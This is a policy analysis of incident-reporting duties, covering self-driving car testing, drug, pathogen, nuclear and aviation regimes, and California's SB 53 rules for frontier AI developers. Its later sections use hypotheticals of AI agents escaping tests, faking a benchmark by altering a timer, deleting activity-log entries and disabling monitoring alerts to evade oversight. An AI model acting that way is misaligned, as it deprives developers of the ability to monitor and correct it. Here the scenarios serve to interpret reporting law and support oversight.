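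The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, Uber's poor supervision of its operators, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

### What Arizona did not receive

The NTSB also found that Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving autonomously between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. In two, a pedestrian damaged a stationary Uber car. In one, the Uber car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and in another, the operator hit a parked car while swerving away from oncoming traffic.

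A manager at Uber described a worse record. According to *The Information*, Robbie Miller emailed executives five days before Herzberg's death to complain that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. That rate is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's count of 37 incidents in a year and a half, though Miller may have been including damage that occurred while employees were driving, which the NTSB's figure leaves out. Soon after the crash, *The New York Times* reported from internal documents that Uber had been struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. Interventions are not a good measure of safety, for the same reasons that California's disengagement rates were misleading. Still, the public learned about Uber's interventions in Arizona from a leak, whereas California would have required the company to file takeover figures with the state.

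A reporting duty might not have saved Herzberg. A regulator who received all 37 reports would have read mostly about other drivers' mistakes. Disengagement reports might have been more useful if operators had often taken over for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, but someone would still have had to notice the pattern and act on it in time. Reporting also would not have stopped the operator from looking at a phone.

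The NTSB's recommendations covered the period before testing starts. It recommended that Arizona require each developer to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and that the state have experts evaluate each application. It also recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from anyone who intended to test on public roads.

Today the federal order would require a report of the Tempe crash within five days, wherever in the United States it happened. It would also cover the crashes into the post and the parked car, even if the damage was slight, because the test car hit them. Most of the 33 crashes in which another driver hit the Uber car would need a report only if the crash was serious or the damage was likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA would still receive no routine reports of takeovers that ended without a crash.

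### How California gets reports from other states

California can require a company to report on its testing in other states before granting it a permit, although it has no authority over that testing itself. Under the California DMV's rules for heavy trucks, a developer must drive 500,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before it can apply to test without one. Up to 400,000 of those miles may be in other states if the developer submits the reports that California would have required for them. These include the number of driving system failures, a full description of each one's cause, copies of the federal crash reports, and hard-braking events.

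This is a clever way to learn about failures in other states, because companies report them to get credit for the miles they drove there. But a developer with an embarrassing record in Texas can avoid reporting it by doing all its qualifying miles in California. It can also wait to apply, because the out-of-state summary covers only the year before the application. Developers of ordinary self-driving cars need far fewer miles (50,000) and get no equivalent credit for driving elsewhere, so California does not routinely learn about their failures in other states.

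This can leave a large share of testing out of the public record. Waymo said its cars had driven more than 2.3 million autonomous miles by the end of November 2016, but its first two disengagement reports together covered about 1.06 million, less than half. Some of the missing miles predated the reporting rule, and some were driven in other states.

### Crashes that happen only in simulation

A crash that happens only in simulation is not reportable to either agency. The federal definition of a crash requires a physical impact, and California's definition of testing requires a vehicle on a public road.

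A count of simulated crashes would be nearly meaningless. Engineers can simulate one awkward left turn ten thousand times, changing the oncoming car's speed slightly each time. If the simulated car crashes in 300 runs, the engineers have found one problem, and the count depends mostly on which speeds they tried. A company that searched harder for faults would also report more crashes.

Tests in simulation or on a track can reveal a fault in cars that are already on the road. Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that its vehicles have a safety defect, whether it found the defect on the road or in simulation. But the duty begins only when the manufacturer concludes that there is a defect, which comes much later than noticing that something went wrong in a test.

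The case for leaving simulation out also depends on simulated tests being harmless. A simulated car can't hurt anyone, but an AI agent attacking a simulated company network might, because it uses real software and the same commands would work on a real company's computers if the agent could reach them.

### Replaying a real takeover

Companies also use simulation to estimate what a car would have done if its test driver had not taken over. This mattered under California's old rule, when companies had to report a takeover without a detected technology failure only if it was needed for safe operation.

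In its first disengagement report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, Google (whose self-driving project later became Waymo) explained how it simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Its cars recorded their sensor data. After a takeover, engineers replayed the data in a simulator up to the moment the driver intervened, then let the software continue driving. The simulator also had to predict what nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians would have done. If the simulated car hit something, Google called it a "simulated contact".

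Google's drivers took over many thousands of times a year, and the company considered the great majority of these takeovers routine. The report listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles. The technology had failed in 272 of them. Google judged that the driver had needed to take control for safety in the other 69, and 13 of those ended in a contact when simulated. Google attributed ten of the 13 contacts to its own car and three to other road users.

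The same driving therefore produces very different rates depending on which events are counted. There was one reported disengagement every 1,244 miles, one takeover for safe operation every 6,150 miles, and one simulated contact every 32,600 miles. Including all the routine takeovers would have made the interval much shorter than any of these.

Replaying takeovers in simulation is reasonable, because a driver's feeling that a situation was about to go wrong is weak evidence and a careful reconstruction can improve on it. Replays can also show whether the software is getting better. Eight of Google's 13 simulated contacts came in the first 53,000 miles or so, up to the end of 2014, and five came in the next 370,000. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 times. The software had most likely improved, although easier roads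 or a different simulator could have had the same effect.

Using the replay to decide which takeovers to report is a problem because the company that built the car also built the simulator, and both may contain the same mistake. If the car's software wrongly predicts that an oncoming motorcycle will slow down, and the simulator models motorcycles in the same way, the replay will show the motorcycle slowing and the car turning safely. This check is most likely to miss errors that the engineers haven't thought of, which are also the ones a regulator would most like to hear about. An outsider who receives only the final list can't tell how many takeovers the company excluded because of the replay.

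An earlier draft of the California DMV's 2018 rules would have made companies state what type of incident each takeover had prevented. The DMV dropped this requirement before adopting the rules, along with a requirement to say whether a disengagement was safety-related or part of a planned test. A company could therefore keep using a prediction to decide whether a takeover counted, without having to report the prediction.

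### The simulation clause of 2026

According to the California DMV, Section 227.56 of the new rules requires companies to report all driving system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how a crash or other event would probably have turned out.

Suppose a car's software loses sight of a parked lorry for half a second and the driver brakes. In the replay, the software finds the lorry again and stops the car with two metres to spare. Under the old rule, the company could have argued that safety had not required the driver to step in. Under the new rule, the company must report the takeover if losing the lorry was a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably, even though the car stops in time in the replay.

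Simulation still has a role because of that "if". The clause deals with predictions about how an event would have ended, but a company may also need to establish whether there was a malfunction at all. When a nervous driver takes over outside a school, a replay may show that the software had detected every child and was already slowing the car. That is good evidence that nothing had failed, and the company should take it into account.

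A company could try the same argument with the lorry, saying that software that recovers in half a second and stops in time is driving reliably, so there was no failure for the clause to apply to. In practice, the same replay would be used to answer both questions.

The DMV would probably object that this reintroduces the predicted outcome under another name, and the clause strongly supports that objection. But the DMV can't raise it without knowing about the takeover, and a company that has decided there was no failure won't have reported it.

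### Tesla's almost empty reports

Tesla's filings show that a report limited to public roads in one state can reveal little about a large test programme. Tesla reported 550 autonomous miles and 182 disengagements in California for 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* counted 2,578 failures that year among the nine companies that had tested on the state's roads. Tesla accounted for about 7% of the failures and less than 0.1% of the miles. It reported no autonomous miles for 2017 or 2018. For 2019 it reported 12.2 miles, from a single demonstration drive, and no disengagements.

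In its letter to the DMV about 2017, Tesla explained that it tested in simulation, in laboratories, on test tracks and on public roads around the world. It also ran software in "shadow mode" in its customers' cars. The software works out what it would do but doesn't control the car, so engineers can compare its decisions with the human driver's. A driver can't disengage software that isn't controlling the car, and none of the miles driven in shadow mode counted as autonomous.

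Location only partly explains why some takeovers were missing from the disengagement reports. When Tesla later gave customers software that could steer through city streets, it told the DMV that this was driver assistance because a human had to supervise it constantly. These drivers' takeovers did not appear in the reports, even though the cars were on public roads in California.

The 2026 definition gives companies less control over this classification. The California DMV now counts a vehicle as autonomous if the company designed it with the goal that it would drive itself. The department may consider demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage when deciding this. Whether a particular driver assistance product would count as autonomous depends on what the DMV accepts as evidence of that goal.

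A zero in such a report means only that the company did no driving that it had to report. None of this shows that Tesla's filings were false or that its testing was unsafe.

### The permit application and the safety case

Regulators can also learn about private testing when a company asks for permission. Before a company can test on public roads, the California DMV requires it to have tested under controlled conditions that resemble, as closely as practicable, the conditions it intends to drive in. California doesn't require companies to report individual failures from this private testing.

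Instead, the company must describe its testing in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. Every application to obtain or renew a testing permit must include a comprehensive description of the safety case. The description must cover how the company tests its system and deals with test failures, and must explain how it manages safety risks, "with examples of detected safety incidents and how they were addressed". The rules do not limit these examples to public roads, so they could include the dummy on the track.

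When a company wants to test without a driver, the DMV can also request any further information it considers necessary to assess the vehicle's safety. This power is broader than the DMV's power to ask about incidents because it doesn't depend on where something happened.

California DMV already asked about track testing under its 2018 rules. A company that wanted to move from testing to deployment had to summarise its testing on "public or private roads or tracks", including the miles driven, the methods used to validate the car's performance, and any collisions involving its test vehicles. The DMV said it needed this to substantiate the company's claim to have tested the technology.

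An entry in a monthly incident report gives the time, place and cause of one failure. A safety case can also show that engineers found the same fault on the track, traced it to how the software tracks moving objects, and retested the repair in simulation. The NTSB wanted Arizona to ask for a plan of roughly this kind.

It is a poor substitute for a reporting duty in other respects. The company chooses the examples, and because it is trying to persuade the DMV to grant a permit, it will tend to pick incidents it handled well. Testing permits last two years, so the department might not learn of a serious failure on a track just after a renewal until the next renewal, if the company mentions it at all. Companies can also ask the DMV to keep confidential business information out of the published version.

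For a company with filings like Tesla's, the safety case may still be more informative than the monthly report. A report of zero miles gives the DMV nothing to ask about, but a company applying for a permit or a renewal now has to explain how it tests its software, including the testing it does elsewhere.

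## Drug, pathogen and nuclear rules that require reports from inside the facility

A laboratory that spills anthrax must tell the US government immediately, even if the spill stays inside the building. Companies that run drug trials or nuclear plants have similar duties, but a company that crashes a self-driving car on its own test track doesn't have to report the crash. Drug, pathogen and nuclear regulators wanted to act before harm reached the public, so their reporting rules had to cover events inside the facility. The table compares these rules with a voluntary system in aviation.

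| Regime | What triggers a report | Must someone suffer harm? | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental drugs | A serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or a laboratory finding that suggests a significant risk to people | Not for laboratory findings | 7 or 15 days |
| Dangerous pathogens | Theft, loss, exposure of a worker, or escape from primary containment | No | Immediately |
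| Nuclear plants | Among other things, a condition that could have prevented a safety function | No | 8 hours for that trigger |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anything that a pilot or other aviation worker considers unsafe | No | None, because reporting is voluntary |

### Reactions and laboratory findings in drug trials

Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As the trial's sponsor, the company must then report safety problems under *IND safety reporting*, section 312.32 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

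Patients in trials often get worse because of the disease they already had. The sponsor therefore reports a patient's reaction only if it is serious and unexpected and there is evidence that the drug caused it. Serious reactions include death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if it doesn't appear in the investigator brochure, which tells the trial's doctors about the drug's known risks, or is more severe or specific than the brochure describes. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes.

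How much evidence the sponsor needs to report an event depends on how common the event is. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, is enough, because the syndrome is rare and often caused by drugs. One heart attack in a trial of elderly patients usually isn't, because some of them would have had one anyway. The sponsor has to compare the patients who took the drug with those who didn't, and report if heart attacks are more frequent among those who took it. Most companies that test cars or AI models have no such control group.

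If an unexpected reaction kills a patient or puts one at immediate risk of death, the sponsor has seven calendar days from first receiving the information to report it. A reaction that might have killed the patient had it been more severe does not count as life-threatening, so this deadline does not cover it.

For other reports, the sponsor has 15 days from when it determines that the information qualifies. Before 2010, the 15 days ran from when the sponsor first received the information, and FDA's web summary, *IND application reporting safety reports*, still describes the deadline that way. The newer wording gives sponsors time to look into a puzzling case, but it also lets a slow sponsor delay the start of its own deadline. To prevent this, the regulation requires sponsors to review and investigate safety information promptly.

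The sponsor must consider information from any country, including reports from foreign regulators and experience with the drug where it is already on sale. A drug company with an IND therefore can't avoid the FDA's reporting rules by running some of its trials abroad, the way Uber could avoid California's by moving its cars to Arizona.

### Animal tests

Drug sponsors' duty to report laboratory findings is the closest parallel to reporting failures on a test track. A sponsor must report any finding from tests on animals or on cells in a dish that suggests a significant risk to people taking the drug, even if someone else ran the test. The regulation's examples are evidence that the drug causes mutations, birth defects or cancer, or that it badly damages an organ at around the dose people will receive.

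Toxicologists deliberately give animals harmful doses, so a duty to report every sick rat would be useless. Suppose a drug is in a human trial while a long study in rats is finishing. If rats on a hundred times the human dose develop kidney damage, the sponsor probably has nothing to report. If rats develop it on the human-equivalent dose, the sponsor must tell the FDA and every doctor in the trial within 15 days of determining that the finding qualifies, even if all the patients are well. The sponsor therefore reports what the study revealed about the risk to people, without reporting every harm the study was meant to produce.

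Trials that measure deaths raise a similar problem. Researchers testing whether a heart drug prevents deaths expect some patients to die, and the sponsor reports those deaths as the trial's plan sets out. But a death from an unexpected cause can still require an urgent report. If a patient dies of a violent allergic reaction to the drug, for example, the sponsor must report it by the normal deadline.

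The duty under section 312.32 applies only once a company has filed an IND, the application to test a drug on people. If a company abandons a drug after bad results in rats and never files an IND, this rule does not require it to tell the FDA anything. This limit is reasonable because a drug that nobody takes can't hurt a patient.

### Too many drug reports

The FDA (2010) adopted the current wording partly to reduce uninformative reports. Sponsors had been reporting many events that the patients' diseases could easily explain. The regulation now requires sponsors to have evidence of a causal link before reporting an individual reaction, and to analyse each new report in light of earlier, similar ones.

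Even under a narrower definition, sponsors have an incentive to over-report, because an unnecessary report only adds some paperwork, while failing to file a required one could end the trial. The regulation also lets a sponsor file a report and still deny that its drug caused the reaction, which makes reporting less risky. This helps with the conflict between learning and accountability, but it also removes one of the few reasons to hold back a weak report.

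### Spills and exposures in pathogen laboratories

The US health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates germs and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. These "select agents" include the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. *Notification of theft, loss, or release* (42 CFR § 73.19) requires anyone who discovers the theft, loss or release of a select agent to report it immediately.

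A release occurs when a worker has contact with the agent that could cause infection, or when the agent escapes the primary barriers of the containment area. A common primary barrier is a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated box that the scientist reaches into. If a flask of anthrax bacteria breaks on the laboratory floor, the laboratory must report a release, even if the room is airtight, the scientist is wearing a respirator and nobody falls ill. It has no release to report if the flask breaks inside the cabinet and nothing gets out. The regulator therefore learns that an inner barrier has failed while an outer one, the room, still holds.

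The laboratory must report by telephone, fax or email and estimate how much of the agent escaped and how many people may have been exposed. It must then submit a full form within seven days. The first report can therefore arrive before anyone knows whether a worker has caught the disease.

Laboratories must report thefts and losses even if they recover the material. In 2024 they reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory recovered what it had lost, and the other eight cases involved record-keeping problems, such as staff using up a sample without updating the inventory. Most of these events were trivial in hindsight, but when a vial of a dangerous germ goes missing, the laboratory can't tell at first whether someone stole it or forgot to update the records.

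### One illness in 488 reports

The Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports of releases in 2023. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 273.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of releases | 215 | 273 |
| From registered laboratories and other registered bodies | 87 | 83 |
| From unregistered ones | 128 | 190 |
| Releases involving exposure of workers | 169 | 231 |
| People who received health services afterwards | 764 | 945 |
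| People who fell ill | 1 | 0 |

The one person who fell ill worked for an unregistered organisation and had cut themselves while dissecting an infected animal outdoors. They later recovered. Registered organisations filed 170 release reports over the two years, and none of the releases made anyone ill. A rule that required reports only of illness would have produced one report in that time, about an accident outside a laboratory.

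The number of illnesses may have been low because most exposures were too slight to infect anyone, or because prompt treatment prevented some illnesses, since the health services included antibiotics as well as monitoring for symptoms. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show that the reporting duty prevented illness, because laboratories would probably have treated their staff without it.

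The total number of reports rose by 27% from 2023 to 2024, although reports from registered bodies fell slightly. The increase came entirely from unregistered bodies, such as hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample. Staff may have handled the sample on an open bench before identifying the agent, because they had no reason to expect anything dangerous. In 2024, 876 of the 945 people who received health services were at unregistered bodies, so if only registered laboratories had to report, the programme would have missed most of the exposed workers.

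The figures also depend on which agents are on the list. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis isn't a select agent, so this rule doesn't require a laboratory to report spilling it. In January 2025 the government removed three species of *Brucella*, which infect livestock and people, from the list. Workers' exposures to them are no longer counted, so a fall in later figures would not by itself mean that laboratories had become safer.

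Some laboratories also fail to report. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used for experiments on *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes it. The university did not report the infection until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, requested its records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the university's work with select agents, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

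### Conditions that could have disabled a nuclear plant's safety systems

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear power plants. Section 50.72 of its regulations requires operators to notify it within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of most other reportable events. Section 50.73 requires a detailed written report within 60 days. The two sections' lists of reportable events overlap but are not identical.

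Both sections cover events and conditions that "could have prevented" a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor, removing the heat the fuel still produces after shutdown, or controlling the release of radioactive material. They apply even if the function was not needed at the time.

Suppose a plant relies on two diesel generators to run its emergency pumps if the power grid fails. In a routine test, one generator fails to start but the other works. The operator doesn't have to report this under the safety-function trigger, because the working generator could have run the pumps. If neither generator could have started, the operator must report it, even if the grid never failed and the plant ran normally.

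The Code of Federal Regulations requires the quick notice for a condition that "at the time of discovery" could have prevented a safety function. Its trigger for the written report omits those words, so the written report also covers problems that have already ended. If engineers find out in June that both generators were out of order for a week in March but have worked since, the operator doesn't have to call the NRC under the quick-notice trigger but must still send a written report.

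Under this trigger, as under California's old disengagement rule, people must judge what could have happened. This trigger is easier to apply because the functions are fixed in advance and the plant's licence sets requirements for the equipment, such as how quickly a generator must start. Engineers may disagree about a borderline case, but they start from the same list of functions and equipment, whereas self-driving car companies had no such list when they decided whether safety had "required" a takeover.

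Operators don't have to report starting a safety system as part of a planned test, so they can test as often as they like without sending the NRC reports of successful tests. Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer set of rules for nuclear plants, contains the same exception. But if the test reveals that the system would have failed when needed, the safety-function trigger can still apply.

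### Cutting back nuclear reports

The NRC has also had triggers that were too broad. Operators once had to report whenever a plant was "outside the design basis", meaning outside the conditions its designers had planned for. According to the NRC, this sometimes led to reports of events with little safety significance. It removed the trigger in 2000 because an important departure would still be reportable under another trigger, such as the possible loss of a safety function.

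In the same revision, the NRC proposed a new trigger based on failures of individual components. Commenters objected that operators would have to screen every such failure and that many of the resulting reports would cover events with little or no effect on safety. The final rule in the Federal Register (2000) kept the trigger but limited it to cases where a single cause could have prevented two or more "trains or channels" in different systems from performing a safety function. A train is a set of equipment that can perform a safety function by itself.

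For example, a supplier might deliver the wrong grease, and mechanics might use it in one cooling pump and one emergency generator. Each machine has a spare, so the plant hasn't lost either system. But the same grease could end up in the spares, which would then offer little protection. This is a good reason to report a fault that looks minor. Fifty self-driving cars running the same faulty software pose a similar problem.

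The NRC says one aim of both rules is to reduce unnecessary reports. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, petitioned it to go further and end quick notices for non-emergency events, arguing in part that the NRC's inspectors at the plants already learn about them. That argument is plausible for nuclear plants only because they have inspectors on site. The regulations still included the eight-hour trigger for safety functions in July 2026.

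### NASA's voluntary system for aviation

In October 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

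The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Anyone who works in aviation can send it a confidential report, and it receives about 100,000 in a typical year. NASA's analysts alert the people who can fix urgent hazards and add a selection of the anonymised reports to a public database.

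The FAA may not use a report sent to NASA to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will not fine that person or suspend their licence as long as they sent NASA a report within ten days and had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not have involved an accident or a crime, and must not reveal a lack of competence.

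The protection is narrower than full immunity. The FAA can still record that a pilot broke a rule, and it can punish deliberate violations that it discovers independently. NASA does not protect a reporter's identity if the report describes a crime or an accident. The penalty waiver applies only to individuals, so an airline can't avoid a penalty by sending NASA a report about its own maintenance.

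A voluntary system also can't reliably show how often something happens. If reports of runway mix-ups double, pilots may be making more mistakes, or they may have become more willing to report. The protection probably skews the reports too, because a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has more to gain from filing a report than one who noticed a confusing sign. NASA can still learn from a single good report why a sign was confusing.

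Mandatory reporting systems miss events too. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that few of the people required to report some adverse reactions to vaccines do so, and suggest that reporting works better when the people who must do it also want the problem fixed or get some protection. Aviation still requires operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately, and confidential reports help reveal the mistakes that come before them.

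### Licences, measures and inspectors

The drug, pathogen and nuclear regulators decide whether the work may be done. The FDA can halt a trial, the Federal Select Agent Program can suspend a laboratory's registration, and the NRC can shut down a plant. A report can therefore lead directly to a decision on whether the work may continue, and a company that hides an event risks losing its permission to operate as well as being fined. By contrast, no US law requires a company to get a licence before it trains or tests a frontier AI model.

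These industries also have shared standards for what counts as a failure. A sponsor compares a patient's reaction with the brochure, and a plant operator compares a generator with the requirements in its licence. Bommasani and colleagues point out that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Developers also choose the technical boundaries of their own tests. If an AI agent reaches the internet through a connection that a tester left open, the developer could argue that the connection was part of the test environment, so the agent never left it. A laboratory could not plausibly make the same argument about a pathogen spilled outside its safety cabinet.

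Inspectors help check whether companies have reported what they should. The NRC stations inspectors at operating nuclear plants, and the FDA inspects clinical trials. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some unannounced, and issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025. *Incident response*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires registered laboratories to have a written plan for thefts, losses and releases, so inspectors can compare what staff did with the plan.

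Inspection doesn't guarantee honest reports. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier checks of the lid, even though the agency had inspectors at the plant.

No US regulator routinely inspects AI developers' internal tests. Both inspecting the tests and reading the reports would require technical staff. Bommasani and colleagues note that the federal system for mandatory cyber incident reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. An AI inspector's job could be easier than a laboratory inspector's in one respect, because a developer can record every command an agent runs, while a spill may leave no trace once someone has cleaned it up. An inspector with access to those records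 could compare them with the company's reports.

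## California's definition of a critical safety incident

California has no inspectors at AI developers' tests, so it relies on the companies to report what goes wrong. SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

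A company must report a "critical safety incident". Most failures in internal testing do not meet the definition, because three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm and the fourth requires the company to conclude that its model has become more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Which companies and models the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but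 several other duties apply only to large ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies the law covers, because it doesn't require developers to publish how much computing power they used. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Others may have crossed the threshold without announcing it. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

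The threshold also creates a gap during training. Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a quarter of the way through, the model breaks out of a coding exercise and someone gets hurt. The company is already a frontier developer because it intends to cross the threshold, but it has to report only incidents involving its frontier models. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This model hasn't reached that number, so on a literal reading the company doesn't have to report the incident, though the law encourages reports about smaller models. The gap is probably narrow for the biggest models, since developers tend to give a model tools late in training.

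### Three kinds that require harm

| What happens | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm as a result |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | The deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

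The first kind covers stolen or altered weights, but only when the theft or alteration leads to an injury. The law doesn't specify who has to copy the weights, so it could cover copying by a person or by the model itself. If a spy steals the weights of an unreleased model and sells them to a foreign army, the company has no incident of this kind to report until someone is injured as a result. By then, the company may have no way of knowing that its model was involved.

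The second kind depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
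- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information already public in much the same form. LawAI points out that the list also leaves out cyberattacks directed by a person, however large.

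The act is not entirely clear about how much harm the second kind requires. Because it defines a catastrophic risk by its size, the more natural reading is that the risk hasn't come true until the damage passes $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena (2026) read it that way in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. But if an unsupervised agent attacked a bank and destroyed $300 million of property, and could perhaps have destroyed $1.2 billion, a regulator might argue that a catastrophic risk had partly come true. The legislature's instruction that courts interpret the act liberally would support that argument.

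The third kind of incident, loss of control, must be reported even if it causes only a single minor injury. If an agent escapes from a test and switches off a set of traffic lights, and a cyclist breaks her wrist as a result, the company must report it. If the agent instead deletes a retailer's order records and costs it $200 million, the incident doesn't fall under this kind, because nobody was physically hurt. This is odd, since the company may learn just as much about the model and the test from the second escape.

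The law also doesn't define loss of control. A developer that didn't notice what its agent was doing might say that it never lost control, because it could have shut the agent down at any time.

Legislators chose the harm requirements deliberately. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, says that they had narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, to address opponents' concerns. They had made the law stricter in one respect by lowering the death threshold, which the committee was still describing in July as more than 100 deaths. This history makes it hard to argue that courts should stretch the first three kinds to cover harmless escapes. The Office of Emergency Services seems to agree, since it told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every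 cybersecurity incident at an AI company and that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold.

### Deception of the developer

The fourth kind is the only one that can cover a near miss or a precursor. It applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

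An agent can break out of a test without deceiving anyone. If a tester leaves an internet connection open and the agent uses it, with every command visible in the activity log, that is a containment breach but probably not deception. It becomes deception if the agent edits the log to hide the connection. A company may need a long investigation to tell the two apart, particularly if it has to work out whether the agent was hiding something or merely tidying up files.

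The deception must also be against the developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count. The definition is harder to apply when a model fools an outside laboratory during a test. If the laboratory works for the developer, its monitoring is arguably the developer's own. But the developer may have nothing to report if the laboratory is independent and running its own checks, because the model has then subverted someone else's monitoring.

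Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is probably the hardest to meet. The law gives no baseline for measuring the increase. A company could compare the model with its previous one, with its own last risk assessment, or with what it believed the day before the incident, and the answer may depend on which it picks. They also object more broadly that a company may have to gather the information the report was supposed to produce before it can know whether an incident shows increased risk.

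### Deception in two kinds of test

California's definition excludes deception in "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exclusion, the companies that searched hardest for deception would have the most to report.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model will hide a forbidden action. It puts the model in charge of a simulated share-trading account, forbids one trade, and lets the model edit the log that its supervisors read. The model makes the trade and deletes the entry. The developer doesn't have to report this, because the test was designed to find out whether the model would do it.

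Now suppose the developer asks the same model to make a slow program run faster. The model can't do it, so it alters the timer that measures the speed and then deletes its commands from the activity log so the monitoring software won't flag them. This test was designed to measure coding skill, so the exclusion doesn't apply. The model has used a deceptive technique against its developer's monitoring, and the company must report it if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

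The company could say that a model that cheats at a coding exercise hasn't made a catastrophe more likely. The state could reply that the company relies on its logs to catch much worse behaviour, and now knows that the model will tamper with them. The state's argument is stronger if the model can also break into computer networks, because it could then do serious damage and hide it. Deleting the same log might therefore be reportable for a very capable model but not for a weaker one, which seems reasonable.

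The trading test is harder to classify if the model surprises the testers by finding the real monitoring system behind the pretend log and turning off its alerts. The exclusion still applies if "this behavior" means deception in general, but not if it means the particular deception that the testers set out to provoke. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion narrowly, asking whether the testers had designed the evaluation to elicit the specific technique. That reading fits the exclusion's purpose better, since a company should be able to run a planned test without filing a report, but the testers didn't plan for the model to disable the real alerts.

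The exclusion can also leave important results unreported. If the model deletes the forbidden trade in 95% of runs, up from 2% for the previous model, the company may have strong evidence that the risk has increased but still have no critical safety incident to report. The drug rules, by contrast, require reports of alarming results from planned tests.

Developers also control the evidence about what a test was for. SB 53 doesn't require them to record a test's purpose before running it, so a developer could decide afterwards that a broad test of "agent behaviour" had been designed to elicit deception.

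The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. Mission Local overstates it by describing SB 53 as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. If an agent escapes its developer's control and injures someone during any evaluation, the developer must report it. Deception during a training run should also count unless the developer can show that the run was itself an evaluation designed to elicit it.

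### What a company reports, and when

A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form must have fields for the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use. If the company later learns more, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

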